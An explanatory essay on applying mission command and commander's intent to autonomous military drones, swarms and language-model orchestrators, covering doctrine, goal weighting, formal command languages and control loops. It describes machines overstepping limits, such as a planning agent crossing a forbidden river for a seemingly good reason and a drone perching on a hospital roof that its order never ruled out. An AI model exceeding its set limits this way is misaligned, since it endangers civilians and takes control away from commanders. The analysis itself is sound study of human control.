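# Delegating discretion to autonomous military systems that act on a commander's intent

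## Commander's intent and the freedom it gives human subordinates

In mission command, superiors state what they want to achieve and why, set limits, and let subordinates decide how to act within them. Most Western armies profess it, and NATO has adopted it as its command philosophy. It developed among people who trained together, could question one another and had to answer for what they did. Armed forces are now acquiring machines that can pursue a goal without step-by-step instructions, and some researchers want armed forces to command them in the same way. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, propose that a machine should act on its own within a human commander's intent, much as a junior officer does. Whether that can work depends first on what mission command requires of the junior officer.

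### Two orders for one task

Suppose a brigade will attack a town on the west bank of a river tomorrow morning. Enemy reserves wait on the east bank, and the brigade commander sends a company of about a hundred soldiers to keep them there. A detailed order might read:

> Leave camp at 0400 by the mill road. Reach the north bridge by 0530. Fix charges to the second pier and fire them at 0600. Return by the same road.

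An order built on intent might read:

> We attack the town at 0600 and I don't want the reserves across the river to interfere. Keep them on the east bank until noon. I expect you to do it by destroying the north bridge. At noon I want us holding the town, the reserves still on their side, and the south bridge fit for our own tanks.

Suppose the company arrives to find that a flood has carried off the north bridge and the enemy is crossing by ferry a mile downstream. Under the detailed order, the captain can blow up what is left of the bridge, or report and wait. German soldiers call this kind of command *Befehlstaktik*, and an essay on the Australian defence site The Forge identifies the same weakness in it, because once the situation has changed, the subordinate can do nothing different until a new order comes. Under the second order, the captain goes to the ferry without waiting for new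 instructions.

The second order makes this possible by including the commander's intent, a short statement meant to guide subordinates when orders no longer fit. Australian doctrine, which Hepworth and colleagues quote, divides it into purpose, method and end state. The purpose is the reason for the operation, here to let the brigade take the town undisturbed. The method is broadly how the commander expects to achieve this, by cutting the crossing. The end state describes the conditions the commander wants to exist when the operation is over. A nervous captain might also destroy the south bridge to be safe. That would serve the purpose, but the end state rules it out.

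Armies differ a little over the middle term, method. The US Army's manual *Mission Command* (2019) replaces it with "key tasks", which the force as a whole must carry out, such as holding a piece of ground. Each comes with its own purpose so that a subordinate can tell when the task no longer matters. The Army wants the whole statement of intent to fit in a brief paragraph that soldiers two levels down can remember. It also wants commanders to write the statement themselves and, if possible, deliver it face to face so that listeners can ask what it means. Field Marshal Slim, who commanded British forces in Burma in the Second World War, drafted only the intention in his operation orders and left the rest to others.

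Detailed orders are still useful when timing must be coordinated, as when helicopters land troops under covering fire or several units cross a river together. In these cases, captains should not improvise their own arrival times. The US Army accepts tight control for the landing phase of a helicopter assault and much looser control once the troops are on the ground, so a single operation can use both kinds of order within an hour.

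### Command and control

Command and control are different tasks, though soldiers say the words as one phrase. Command sets the intent, the limits and the starting conditions: the company's purpose, how far it may go and what it takes along. Control adjusts the operation as the situation changes. For example, the brigade commander exercises control by sending the company a mortar section after learning that the enemy has found more boats.

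*AJP-3*, NATO's doctrine for conducting operations, describes command as an "intrinsically deliberate, human activity" tied to one commander, while a staff often carries out control. The US Army says that command rests mostly on judgement, and control more on things a staff can measure, such as how fast units move and how much they consume.

Mission command loosens control and so relies more on command. A commander who plans to say little during the battle has to get the intent right beforehand. American commanders still have a duty to check on their subordinates and step in with guidance.

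### Where the practice came from

Mission command exists because the person on the spot knows things the commander doesn't, and messages between them arrive late or never. Nineteenth-century weapons made this worse. *Genesis of Mission Command*, from Singapore's defence ministry (MINDEF), recounts how battles grew larger and faster and weapons reached further, until Prussian commanders could no longer follow events directly or command their forces in person. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of the Prussian general staff in 1857, concluded that no plan could be relied on beyond the first clash with the enemy's main force. He also argued that a general who keeps intervening takes on other people's jobs and soon has more than he can do.

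Historians disagree about when mission command began. The US Army traces it to the reforms that followed Napoleon's defeat of Prussia at Jena in 1806. David Stahel, in *Auftragstaktik (Mission Command)*, says those reforms influenced it only indirectly. He begins his account in 1858, when Prince William, then regent, issued a cabinet order against "premature intervention by superiors". In the wars of 1864 to 1871, many junior officers acted without waiting for orders, and some of them made up for their superiors' mistakes.

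The army then argued about it for decades. A party known as the normal-tacticians wanted binding standard procedures because they reasonably feared that officers who followed their own judgement could never coordinate massed troops and fire. The army nonetheless chose independence in its regulations of 1888 and again in those of 1906. The German name, *Auftragstaktik*, comes from the word for a task or mission and did not appear in print until the 1890s.

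The Germans may not have practised it consistently. Stahel reports the work of the historian Marco Sigg, who studied three German divisions in the Second World War and found little independent action at the lower levels. Superiors could direct their juniors closely because radio had improved and they led from near the front. A German training document of 1944 gave the proportions as "Deviation from the order 5%, adherence to it 95%." Sigg's divisions were mostly defending on the Eastern Front, so his findings may understate how independently units acted when attacking. By contrast, he found that senior generals insisted on their freedom so strongly that they went well past their orders, and sometimes against the intent behind them.

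The case for giving subordinates discretion is strongest where communication with headquarters is worst. A good radio removes much of the delay, but the commander still has limited time and learns only part of what a captain on a riverbank can see.

After 1945 many Western armies studied the German successes and gave *Auftragstaktik* much of the credit, as *Moltke's Mission Command Philosophy* recounts. Australia adopted the idea from American and British advocates in the 1990s. NATO made mission command its overarching command philosophy in 2022, but the interviews with senior NATO leaders in *Multinational Mission Command* (2025) point to a gap between the written doctrine and what multinational headquarters do in practice. In the US Army's *TRADOC CG emphasizes the importance of mission command*, General Townsend, who then led the army's training command, admitted that many soldiers found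 the idea "confusing or insincere". Proposals to extend mission command to machines therefore start from a practice that armies have only partly achieved with people.

### When a subordinate may depart from orders

Disciplined initiative is action that a subordinate takes without specific orders, in service of the commander's intent and within its limits. The US Army treats it as a duty, not just a permission. Subordinates follow their orders until they realise the orders no longer suit the situation, perhaps because the enemy has done something unexpected, or because a worse threat or a much better opportunity has appeared. Then they act to achieve the intent and report when they can.

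If the captain at the river has time to call, she reports what she has found and what she proposes to do, so that the brigade commander can judge the effect on everyone else and perhaps send help. If the radio is dead, or the ferry will have landed a battalion before an answer comes, she must decide alone. She must then weigh at least whether going to the ferry furthers the brigade commander's intent and whether the gain outweighs the risk of disrupting the wider operation, since another unit may be about to shell the ferry landing. If she still can't tell whether to call or to act, the Army wants her to act, provided she can do it within the intent. When less is at stake, she can announce what she is going to do and then do it unless her commander forbids it.

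The captain may therefore drop the task, but she must still pursue the purpose. Whatever the commander's intent, she also remains bound by the law of war and by the rules of engagement, which are her side's standing instructions on when and how it may use force.

This approach deliberately favours action. Under an American field manual of 1941, subordinates were to be censured more severely for inaction and neglected opportunities than for an error of judgement, and German officers learned much the same. Favouring action makes sense if subordinates usually fail by hesitating, but it would make less sense for a subordinate that never hesitates.

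The Army prefers to illustrate commander's intent with cases that went well. In July 1943, winds of up to 40 knots scattered some 3,400 American paratroopers across Sicily, far from their drop zones. Small groups, often only a few men, cut communication lines, set up roadblocks and attacked whatever enemy positions they found. The most exaggerated German reports put their numbers at ten times the true figure. No headquarters had ordered those particular attacks, but they served the drop's purpose of shielding the beach landings. The example of the German tank generals of 1940 and 1941 is less reassuring. Stahel notes that some senior officers pursued their own plans and justified them by a supposed order "to destroy the enemy". If a commander words the purpose that broadly, subordinates can use it to justify almost any action.

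Armies also differ on whether subordinates may openly refuse orders. Prince Friedrich Karl, who commanded a Prussian corps, liked to tell of a staff officer who calmly carried out an order. A general then told the officer that the king had given him his rank so that he would know when to disobey. The German and Australian armies both use the vocabulary of mission command, but according to The Forge, German subordinates may still set aside guidance they judge inconsistent with the situation, while Australian subordinates must follow lawful orders.

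### What the doctrine takes for granted

NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine*, the alliance's senior doctrine publication, says commanders should give each subordinate as much freedom of action as that person's ability allows. A commander therefore has to judge competence before delegating, and does so by watching people work, preferably in training, where mistakes do less harm.

Shared training also allows the order to be short. The US Army tells commanders to leave out of a mission order anything that standing procedures or common knowledge already cover. The brigade commander in the example doesn't tell the captain not to breach the dam upstream or seize hostages on the east bank, because she already knows. Most of the limits she follows aren't written in the order, and a subordinate without her background would have only its few lines to work from.

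Even people with the same training check that they have understood each other. In April 1864 General Grant told General Sherman to break up the Confederate army facing him and damage the enemy's resources for war, and left him "free to execute it in your own way". But Grant also asked for Sherman's plan as early as possible. Sherman's reply restated the aim in his own blunt words and promised not to let side issues distract him, so Grant could judge whether Sherman had understood his intent.

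The commander must trust the subordinate's judgement, and the subordinate must trust the commander to stand behind an honest mistake. NATO holds that this trust develops through shared experience and requires some willingness on both sides to accept errors. It also goes with accepting risk, which the US Army distinguishes from gambling, defined as staking the force without reasonable information about the likely outcome. Subordinates have to take some risks for mission command to work, but gambling is worse than avoiding risk altogether.

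Finally, American doctrine lets commanders delegate authority but never responsibility. The captain answers to her commander for how she used the authority, and the commander still answers for everything the company did. The essay in The Forge argues that it is unfair to hold subordinates responsible for their part if they had no right to question the task, reject it, or ask for more time or resources. On that view, accountability begins with a conversation before the operation, and punishment afterwards is only part of it.

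### Automation, autonomy and the loop

In machines, automation means carrying out steps somebody fixed in advance, like a timer that fires the charges at six. Autonomy means choosing among courses of action in pursuit of a goal, as a drone would if its operator told it to find and watch whatever crossing the enemy was using. The difference is one of degree. The US Defense Department's widely borrowed definition of an autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Other terms describe the degree of human control. With a human in the loop, a person must approve each engagement. With a human on the loop, a person can watch and stop it. With the human out of the loop, nobody does either. Human control is easy to confuse with autonomy, but a drone might plan an entire search by itself and still need a person's approval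 before it fires. A buried mine has the human out of the loop and almost no autonomy, because it chooses nothing.

A drone sent to the river in the captain's place could well be good at finding ferries, and it would not fear the crossing. But it would not have her years of training, and it could not be court-martialed. Which of the qualities that mission command assumes in a subordinate can a machine supply?

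## Stating a commander's intent to a machine

The captain at the river could act on a four-sentence order because she supplied the rest herself, from her training and a fair idea of what her commander would hate. For a machine in her place, someone has to write more of it down. Suppose a commander launches a small surveillance drone at six in the morning with this order:

> Watch the mill road until noon and tell me if tanks come down it. Stay hidden, and save fuel.

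A lieutenant would find nothing odd in this order, but the drone's flight-planning software can't use it as written, because the order contains no test of success and two of its instructions conflict.

### From a sentence to a plan

A person or another program first has to turn "watch the mill road" into a goal condition, a test the drone can apply to tell whether it is succeeding. The test might require the drone to keep the whole stretch from the mill to the bridge in camera view for at least 50 minutes of every hour until noon. The commander never mentioned 50 minutes, so whoever writes the test decides how long a gap is tolerable, and ten minutes is long enough for several tanks to pass unseen.

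There are also hard constraints. For instance, the drone must not cross the river and must keep enough fuel to fly home. The planning software rejects any plan that breaks one of these constraints, however good it is otherwise.

"Stay hidden" and "save fuel" are competing aims, so the software needs numerical weights that set how much of one to give up for more of the other. They can't both be hard constraints, because a drone that must never be seen and never burn fuel could not take off.

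The order also needs reporting triggers, the conditions under which the drone must inform or consult its commander. "Tell me if tanks come down it" is a trigger to inform. A careful commander would add triggers to consult, perhaps for fog over the road or a fuel leak. Each trigger to consult needs a default action, because the drone has to do something while it waits for an answer that may never come.

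### One order, two weightings

Suppose the planning software finds three ways for the drone to spend the morning. The drone can weave low along a wooded ridge, where it is hard to spot but burns a lot of fuel. It can circle over the open fields, where it uses little fuel but is easy to spot. Or it can perch on the roof of the mill, where it would be nearly invisible and use almost no fuel, but would have a view of only half the road.

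The software scores each plan by a cost, and picks the lowest:

cost = *w* × (chance of being spotted) + (1 − *w*) × (share of the tank used)

Here *w* is the weight on staying hidden, between 0 and 1. The table gives the costs for a commander who cares mostly about hiding (*w* = 0.75) and for one who cares mostly about fuel (*w* = 0.25).

| Plan | Sees the whole road | Chance of being spotted | Fuel used | Cost at *w* = 0.75 | Cost at *w* = 0.25 |
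|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weave along the ridge | Yes | 10% | 70% | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| Circle over the fields | Yes | 40% | 30% | 0.375 | 0.325 |
| Perch on the mill | No | 5% | 5% | fails the goal | fails the goal |

The drone stays among the trees all morning under the first weighting and circles in plain sight under the second, even though the commander's words are the same.

The choice flips at *w* = 4/7, or about 0.57. A programmer who knew nothing of the commander's wishes might set both weights to 0.5 to be neutral, and the drone would circle in the open. The weights set how detection risk trades against fuel. At *w* = 0.75, avoiding one percentage point of detection risk is worth three percentage points of fuel. Few commanders have thought about a road in those terms, and many would struggle to give the number.

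Commanders more naturally rank their aims. Hepworth and colleagues describe a fictional commander who orders an uncrewed ground vehicle to carry a wounded soldier to hospital and to put concealment ahead of speed. A vehicle that followed this ranking literally would accept any delay for the slightest gain in concealment. The commander therefore applies the ranking only within an allowed mission time, which is a hard constraint.

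A weight also doesn't record the reason for it. Suppose the commander wanted to save fuel because the drone has to fly again in the afternoon and there is none to spare. If a fuel truck arrives at ten, a lieutenant who knows the reason will stop saving fuel, but a drone with a fixed weight will keep circling in plain sight to save it. The US Army attaches a purpose to each key task to prevent this kind of mistake in people. Programmers can do something similar by making the weight on fuel depend on the afternoon's supply, but only if they anticipate that the supply might change.

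### Formal command languages

One way to keep an order from being mistranslated is to allow only sentences with a single meaning. *JSwarm* (Abbass, Petraki and Hunjet, 2022) presents a language for guiding swarms, groups of simple machines that move together because each one steers by attraction and repulsion. Its grammar comes from Jingulu, an Aboriginal language of northern Australia with only three main verbs: do, go and come. These verbs suit the way swarms steer. "Come" stands for a pull towards a point, "go" for a push away from one, and "do" for staying put.

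The example used to explain JSwarm is a sheepdog herding sheep, where the dog stands for an autonomous vehicle. JSwarm has separate kinds of sentence for behaviour, intent and state. `Dog1.Do.Herd.Herd1` is a sentence of intent, and means that dog 1 must herd herd 1. A behaviour sentence adds places and times. For example, `Dog1.Come((x = 70,y = 20).0.30).Driving(NULL.0.15).Herd0` sends the dog towards a point within 30 seconds, to drive herd 0 for 15 seconds. State sentences let the dog report what it is doing.

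Each sentence corresponds directly to the forces that move the machine, so no part of an order should be lost when it is turned into motion. Abbass and colleagues argue that this makes the system easier to certify. If engineers can show that the system will never accept an unethical order, and that its translation of orders into forces is correct and complete, they can conclude that the controller will not carry out an unethical order.

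A sentence of intent in JSwarm is what an army would call a task. It states who is to do what to whom, but it can't express the reason, the value of the result, or any exceptions. The sheepdog model has weights in the equations that add up the forces, but the commander's sentences don't change them. Adding "Watch the road" to such a language would only require a new verb, but engineers would have to build in "Stay hidden, and save fuel".

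The demonstration is also small. Abbass and colleagues work through one case in a paddock 100 metres square, with a flock in the middle and one stray sheep, and the dog knows exactly where everything is. In every message, the dog reports its own intentions or movements, so the example better shows how people might follow what a machine is doing than how they would command one. Abbass and colleagues left tests with human users for later.

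A related problem is giving people and machines one agreed meaning for a word such as "stray". An ontology does this by formally listing the kinds of thing in a domain and the relations between them. *Onto4MAT* (Hepworth, Baxter and Abbass, 2022) presents a general ontology for teams of people and machines, and it too illustrates the idea with shepherding. Such an ontology could define what counts as hidden, but somebody would still have to specify how much hiding matters.

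Other formal languages have had similarly narrow vocabularies. *Towards an integrated automatic design process for robot swarms* (2022) presents a Swarm Mission Language. Its first version covers three missions (gathering in one place, collecting items and bringing them back, and moving from one location to another), but not watching a road.

Researchers accepted these limits because machines handled ordinary language badly. *How Packaging of Information in Conversation Is Impacted by Communication Medium* (2021) treats this as common knowledge. In the experiments it discusses, people had to put everything about a waypoint in one text message so that their artificial teammate would not lose track of what the words referred to. For the future, it suggests controlled English, which permits only a fixed set of constructions.

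### Orders in plain language

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, have removed much of that obstacle. In January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which brings commercial technology into the American armed forces, launched a prize challenge with the Navy and a Pentagon group for autonomous warfare, worth up to $100 million, for an "Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator". Most military drones still need at least one trained operator to steer them through all but the simplest tasks (Breaking Defense, 2026). The orchestrator would turn a person's plain English into detailed commands for each vehicle in a mixed group. DIU wants it to take a commander's intent from voice, text and touch, according to Defense Daily's *DIU, DAWG, Navy Launch $100 Million Challenge For Autonomous System Control*.

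Lieutenant General Frank Donovan of the Marines asked for "plain language that expresses desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities". His list covers most parts of the drone's order. Effects and timing make up a goal condition, priorities serve as weights, and constraints appear in both. The list omits purpose, which armies put first when they write intent for people.

Knowing the purpose of an order helps resolve conflicts between its instructions. AI Spectrum India's *The US Defence Announces 100m Prize for AI Orchastrator* imagines a user telling the system to scan a coastline, give priority to fast-moving craft, keep radio silence, avoid a certain zone and report back within minutes. The vehicles can't keep radio silence and also report by radio within minutes. An experienced sailor would probably assume that they should stay silent until they find something worth reporting,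 but would assume otherwise if the patrol were meant to stay unnoticed before a landing. The software has to make the same guess or ask.

Nobody outside the programme can yet say how well the entries do this. In November 2026 the US Department of War announced that the orchestrator had advanced. Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026) reports that the results will become public when the challenge ends.

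In academic research, *LLM2Swarm* (2024) put language models into robot swarms and showed a person asking a robot to summarize what the swarm had been doing, then redirecting it in ordinary words. These demonstrations established that such an exchange is possible but gave little evidence of how often it succeeds.

*An LLM-based Framework for Human–Swarm Teaming Cognition in Disaster Search and Rescue*, by Ji, Hu and colleagues, describes a system that uses a language model to work out what the operator intends, then turns that into coordinated actions for a swarm of drones. It succeeded 94% of the time, about as well as experts controlling the drones by hand, and it reduced the operators' mental load. Language models that went straight from the command to the swarm succeeded 11% of the time. Newer models would probably narrow that gap, but the result suggests that the steps between command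 and action matter a great deal, even when the software interprets English well. The result may not carry over to combat, because nearly everyone shares the purpose of a rescue and no enemy is trying to prevent it.

Majeed and Majid (2026), in *CommandSwarm*, worry more about what a language model might invent. Their system takes a spoken or typed order, translates it if necessary, and passes it through a safety filter. A language model then writes a behaviour tree, which is a branching plan of checks and actions. Finally, a program that uses no language model checks the tree against a list of permitted elements, so the robots can do only what is on the list, whatever the operator says. In effect, the language model translates orders into a formal language. This restores some of JSwarm's safety, but it also brings back the limit that Abbass and colleagues point out, that an agent can't take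 up an opportunity its language can't represent. If the designers had listed "bridge" but not "ferry", for example, a swarm at the river could not plan to cross by ferry.

### The back brief

Soldiers check that an order is understood by having the subordinate explain it back, which they call a back brief. Sherman's reply to Grant in 1864 was one. In a fictional scenario by Hepworth and colleagues, an autonomous ground vehicle does the same. Air evacuation is too dangerous, so the commander uses the vehicle, which proposes a quick route across open ground, a partly covered one, and a steep, well-hidden one that might exhaust its batteries. It gives estimates for each, such as travel time, risk of detection and chance of breakdown. The commander chooses the partly covered route and requires the vehicle to report if its exposure rises above the normal limit, and to send a recommendation if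 leaving the route would add more than 5% to the journey. Before setting off, the vehicle restates the mission, the route and the main constraints.

The three routes may be more useful than the restatement, because a commander who can't put a number on concealment can still choose one of them, and the software can roughly infer the weights from that choice. The mill-road drone could similarly report that it plans to hide along the ridge and will have used 70% of its fuel by noon, and a commander who needs it in the afternoon would object at once.

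A restatement can also mislead, because a language model can paraphrase an order accurately while the planner underneath works from a faulty translation. To be useful, the back brief has to come from the version the machine will execute, and it should describe what the machine is going to do. If it only rewords the commander's order, it will match the order even when the translation is faulty.

Even a good back brief covers only what someone thought to discuss. Once the vehicle is under way, dust slows it down, adding 2–3% to its travel time, and it informs the commander without requesting approval. Then a fallen tree blocks the track. The detour would add 7%, so the vehicle requests approval, but it is in a communications dead zone and the message fails. The commander had specified when the vehicle should request approval, but not what it should do if nobody answered. The vehicle follows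 the wider intent to save the soldier, stay under cover and avoid delay, and takes the detour. The commander approves it partway through. The story and its happy ending are invented, but failing to set a default is a realistic mistake.

### Directives signed in advance

Devitt (2023), a philosopher and cognitive scientist, asks in a chapter also called *Meaningful Human Command* whether a commander could make a mission's decisions beforehand, without time pressure, and take responsibility for them then. The chapter starts with cases where the commander cannot discuss decisions with the machine during the mission. A cyber defence may act faster than anyone can follow, an undersea vehicle may do so little for weeks that nobody could keep paying attention, and a swarm may make too many decisions at once.

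She bases her model on the advance care directives that patients have written since the 1970s to refuse treatments such as tube feeding if they later become unable to speak for themselves. A commander would similarly write an "advance control directive" for a machine. The commander would first spend many hours in simulation with lawyers, engineers and experienced operators, slowing down fast events and speeding up slow ones so that people could judge each decision at a human pace. The signed directive would include what the system can do, the conditions it suits, the missions it may carry out, the commander's goals, values and attitude to risk, and who is responsible for which functions. In the field, the system would compare what it senses with the scenarios in the directive, carry out the matching actions, and hand over a record when contact resumed.

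Unlike JSwarm, this format lets a directive state that a commander would rather lose the drone than be seen. A directive can also cover failures to act. Devitt asks what an autonomous vessel should do if it passes a stranded boat full of its own country's citizens and helping them would give away its position, a case that an order to watch a stretch of sea would never cover.

Devitt acknowledges, though, that the medical evidence is discouraging. Some evidence suggests that care directives help, for example with dementia patients, but a great deal suggests that they make little difference to the outcomes that matter. Patients near the end of life revise their decisions as their condition changes, and conversations held in advance rarely go deep enough to cover what happens. Devitt answers that machines are not patients and that their designers can limit them. A commander might be able to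 plan for a narrow set of functions, and the system would be incapable of "changing its mind about the agreement".

Relatives and doctors interpret a care directive by asking what the patient would have wanted. A machine that can't depart from its authorised actions has nobody in that role when the situation matches none of the scenarios. Devitt expects orders for machines to spell out many more options and decision paths than orders for people, who need room for interpretation. The result looks more like a detailed order with many branches than like mission command. It may suit a torpedo sent to disable one ship, one of her examples, much better than a drone on a week's patrol. Her approach is still a proposal, and she leaves the legal and operational details to each country.

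### Payne's argument from incomplete intent

Kenneth Payne, a scholar of strategy at King's College London, raised a deeper difficulty in 2015. Better translation would not remove it, because it concerns what the commander has to translate. Payne, in *Artificial Intelligence versus mission command*, argues roughly as follows:

1. Commanders often discover what they want, and how much they will pay for it, only as events unfold.
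2. An intent fixed before the mission therefore leaves out some of what the commander will turn out to want.
3. Some machines will act too fast for the commander to supply what is missing.
4. Those machines will therefore act on the incomplete version.

He makes the case in general terms, without worked examples. Two of Devitt's examples give some support to the claim that people discover their goals as they go. Patients changed their minds as their illness changed, and a designer tried hundreds of phrases on an image generator before it produced the astronaut a magazine wanted for its cover. Some of the designer's effort presumably went into learning what the software would respond to, but people who commission pictures also learn what they want by looking at the wrong ones, and in war such mistakes can kill people.

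The claim is weaker for small tasks. A commander who wants a road watched until noon will almost certainly still want it watched at ten. How much she is willing to lose to keep it watched is less certain, since she may learn at nine that she has lost her other drones. Over a week, or when soldiers and civilians could die, her view would very likely change. Payne asks how hard a machine should fight and for what end, and hardly any commander could answer that in advance with a number.

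Intent fixed beforehand is indeed incomplete, but so is all intent. This is deliberate, since the US Army wants it to fit in a paragraph. The harm depends on how the gaps are filled. Planning software like that in the mill-road example fills them badly, because it gives zero weight to everything the order leaves out. A fourth plan might be to perch on the roof of the village hospital, with a view of the whole road, a 5% chance of being spotted and 5% of the fuel used. It would score 0.05 at any weighting, the lowest of all the plans, so the software would choose it. But the hospital could lose its legal protection, and the patients could come under fire. The captain would never consider this plan, for reasons that are not in her orders.

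Speed is the premise that varies most from machine to machine. It holds for missile defence and for much of cyber warfare, but not for the mill-road drone, which has six hours, or for an ambulance vehicle moving slowly along a forest track. A dead radio cut that vehicle off, so the premise would be better stated as the commander being unable to correct the machine in time, whatever the reason. Payne himself notes that messages take time and give an enemy something to attack, and that senior commanders have little attention to spare for meddling in tactics. A slow machine with a good radio can still go uncorrected if its commander is busy with forty others.

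### Can a machine fill the gaps?

Human subordinates also act on incomplete intent, and sometimes badly, as the German tank generals did. To show that machines are unfit for mission command, Payne therefore has to show that they fill the gaps in their orders worse than people do. The hospital roof example suggests that older planning software would. Machines can also repeat a mistake on a larger scale, because forty drones running the same faulty translation will all land on hospitals, while forty lieutenants given the same order will probably misread it in different ways, and some will get it right.

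A machine can also ask its commander for guidance, and the commander can then revise the intent. In *Human Informed Adaptive Swarm Mission Planning*, a language model turns a supervisor's guidance into new constraints during the mission, and the software replans for only some of the robots to avoid disrupting the whole operation. In simulated missions with previously unknown danger zones, this improved safety and helped the robots meet deadlines. Payne also accepted that someone could step in before the machine decides, and that where time allows, losing a robot is better than killing the wrong people.

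A machine can ask for guidance only if it detects a reason to ask. A trigger such as "more than 5% late" catches problems the commander foresaw. The drone on the hospital roof is on time, well hidden and full of fuel, so no trigger fires. Some planning systems can also adopt new goals when events differ from their predictions, but here events have matched the drone's predictions.

The most important change since Payne wrote is that language models have background knowledge. The systems he had in mind got their goals and rules of engagement from their designers. A current model reviewing the drone's plans would very likely flag the hospital roof even if nobody had mentioned hospitals, and it could point out before launch that radio silence conflicts with reporting within minutes. It can fill in many of the unwritten limits that officers share, so a commander has less to spell out.

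How much this helps depends on how the model is used. In a design like CommandSwarm, the model writes the plan and simpler software carries it out. The model's knowledge can then improve the order, but it isn't available when the fuel truck arrives at ten o'clock unless the model runs on the drone or the radio works. That knowledge also covers only what nearly any commander would want, while Payne's difficulty concerns what this particular commander will turn out to want, which she may not know herself at six in the morning. An aide who had served with her for years might guess it. A model with good records of her past decisions might learn to guess it too, but none of these systems has been tested on this.

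When it is too risky to let the machine guess how the commander would weigh one goal against another, she can give it a hard constraint instead. She may be unable to say how many lives the road is worth, but she can forbid the machine to fire without an answer from her. This slows the machine, and Payne thought that pausing for guidance would be a poor strategy against an enemy whose machines don't wait.

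## Kinds of discretion, and how much of it to grant

Discretion is the authority to choose between courses of action that the orders leave open. A machine can have a great deal of discretion over one matter and none over another. For example, a commander may forbid a drone to fire without her approval but let it choose its route, its altitude and when to return. A commander therefore needs to specify which decisions the discretion covers before asking how much to grant.

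### Five kinds of discretion

Discretion over route and timing is the most familiar kind. The captain at the river had it under the intent-based order, which specified what she had to achieve by noon but did not mention the mill road. She also had discretion over means, since she could delay the reserves by destroying a bridge, sinking a ferry or blocking the road to the crossing.

A machine has discretion over targets within a class when a person names a kind of target, such as air-defence radars, and the machine picks which one to attack. Discretion over the order of tasks means deciding which job to do first, and so which to leave undone if time runs out. A machine may also have discretion to exceed a limit to serve the commander's purpose. A human driver uses this kind of discretion when he takes the main road against orders because his passenger is bleeding to death.

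Existing weapons combine these kinds of discretion in odd ways. *The Principles of Mission Command Applied to Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Michael, 2020) describes two homing munitions. Israel's Harpy loiters over an area and attacks enemy air defences, and the American LRASM recognises warships by their image, heat and radar profile. Both differ from a ship's defensive gun, which shoots down incoming missiles within seconds, and from a planning agent, which is software that takes a commander's intent and works out orders for a mixed group of vehicles.

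| Discretion over | Homing munition | Defensive gun | Planning agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Route and timing | Some, inside its search area | Timing only | Yes, for every vehicle |
| Means | No | No | Yes |
| Target within a class | Yes | Yes | If the commander allows it |
| Order of tasks | No, it has one task | No, it has one task | Yes |
| Exceeding a limit | No | No | Depends on how engineers build the limit |

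The American definition of an autonomous weapon system covers only one row of this table, the choice of target. The Harpy meets the definition because it chooses its own targets, though it decides very little else. A planning agent that never fires does not, even if it decides which company gets ammunition first.

The munition and the gun are not under mission command in any useful sense, because they cannot drop a task when it stops serving the purpose, as the captain could. A homing munition that is circling when a ceasefire begins will attack the next radar it finds unless someone can still call it off.

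Whether a planning agent can exceed a limit depends on how its engineers implement it. They can write a separate program that rejects any route across the river, as CommandSwarm's checker rejects anything missing from its list, so that the agent can't send a vehicle across. Or they can put "don't cross the river" in the agent's instructions. The agent then weighs that instruction against everything else it reads, and may send a vehicle across for a reason that is, or merely seems, good enough. A commander may want both kinds of limit, but she needs to know which kind each limit is.

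The kinds of discretion also differ in how much harm a mistake can do. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper on software agents in general, lists properties of a task that affect how to delegate it, and several apply to war. One is reversibility, whether anyone can undo the effects, and the paper recommends tighter control over tasks with lasting effects. Others are criticality, how bad a failure would be, and verifiability, how easily someone can check the result. By those standards, a wrong turn on an empty road is a minor mistake, since the vehicle can turn round and its track shows what it did. A strike on the wrong building is irreversible and may destroy the evidence of what the building was. Even the order of tasks can have irreversible effects, because a casualty who comes second on the list may die waiting.

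### Bunker's ratings of the principles

In *Mission Command and Armed Robotic Systems Command and Control*, Bunker (2020) asked whether each of the US Army's seven principles of mission command could apply to a machine. He started from the view that the doctrine is "solely focused on humans waging war", as quoted in a notice of the paper from its publisher, the Association of the US Army. Hepworth and colleagues tabulated his answers in April 2026 and revised most of them. Four of Bunker's answers were "yes and no", which the table lists as "mixed".

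| Principle | Bunker's rating, 2020 | Revised rating, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Yes | Not rated |
| Risk acceptance | Yes | Yes |
| Shared understanding | Mixed | Yes, as functional confidence |
| Commander's intent | Mixed | Yes |
| Mission orders | Mixed | Yes |
| Disciplined initiative | Mixed | Yes, within functional bounds |
| Mutual trust | No | No |

Viher (2020), a Croatian officer who reviewed the paper, gives the reasons. The answer is yes for competence and risk acceptance because engineers can reduce both to calculation and neither involves emotion. Machines can share an understanding of a problem's logic but not of its morality. They can follow intent, carry out mission orders and show initiative only where someone can define the problem mathematically, and they do worse than people as the battlefield grows more complex. The answer is no for trust because it is an emotion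 that builds through shared experience. Bunker also assessed machines against seven qualities of a commander that begin with C and found only competence and communication, with no character, courage, commitment or compassion.

Risk acceptance is the more doubtful of the two clear yeses. A machine can estimate that a route carries a 10% chance of detection, probably better than a tired lieutenant can. Accepting that risk means deciding that the mission is worth it, and answering for the decision if it goes wrong. In Hepworth and colleagues' own story, the vehicle calculates the risks of three routes, and the commander accepts the risk of one by choosing it. The US Army's distinction between risk and gambling raises the same doubt, because a machine that risks a vehicle on bad estimates is gambling, even if its calculations look exact.

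Bunker's reason for the four mixed ratings is now dated. According to Viher, computers at that time had beaten people only in clearly defined settings, such as chess, go and poker. Language models now do useful work on loosely worded tasks that nobody has defined mathematically, so a machine no longer needs a formal problem before it can follow an instruction. That is a good reason to revise the ratings upward, and Hepworth and colleagues cite recent advances in AI, but they rely mostly on a casualty evacuation scenario they invented. The vehicle in it shows disciplined initiative because they wrote it that way, so the scenario illustrates what they mean by the principle but can't show that a real vehicle would meet it.

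They also find no mutual trust, but argue that the missing half may not matter. The vehicle can't trust its commander, but she can develop confidence in what it does within set limits, and they think that could be enough. It may well be enough for the drive to the hospital. Among people, though, trust in the commander lets a subordinate admit a mistake early. Engineers would have to find another way to get early and honest reports from a machine.

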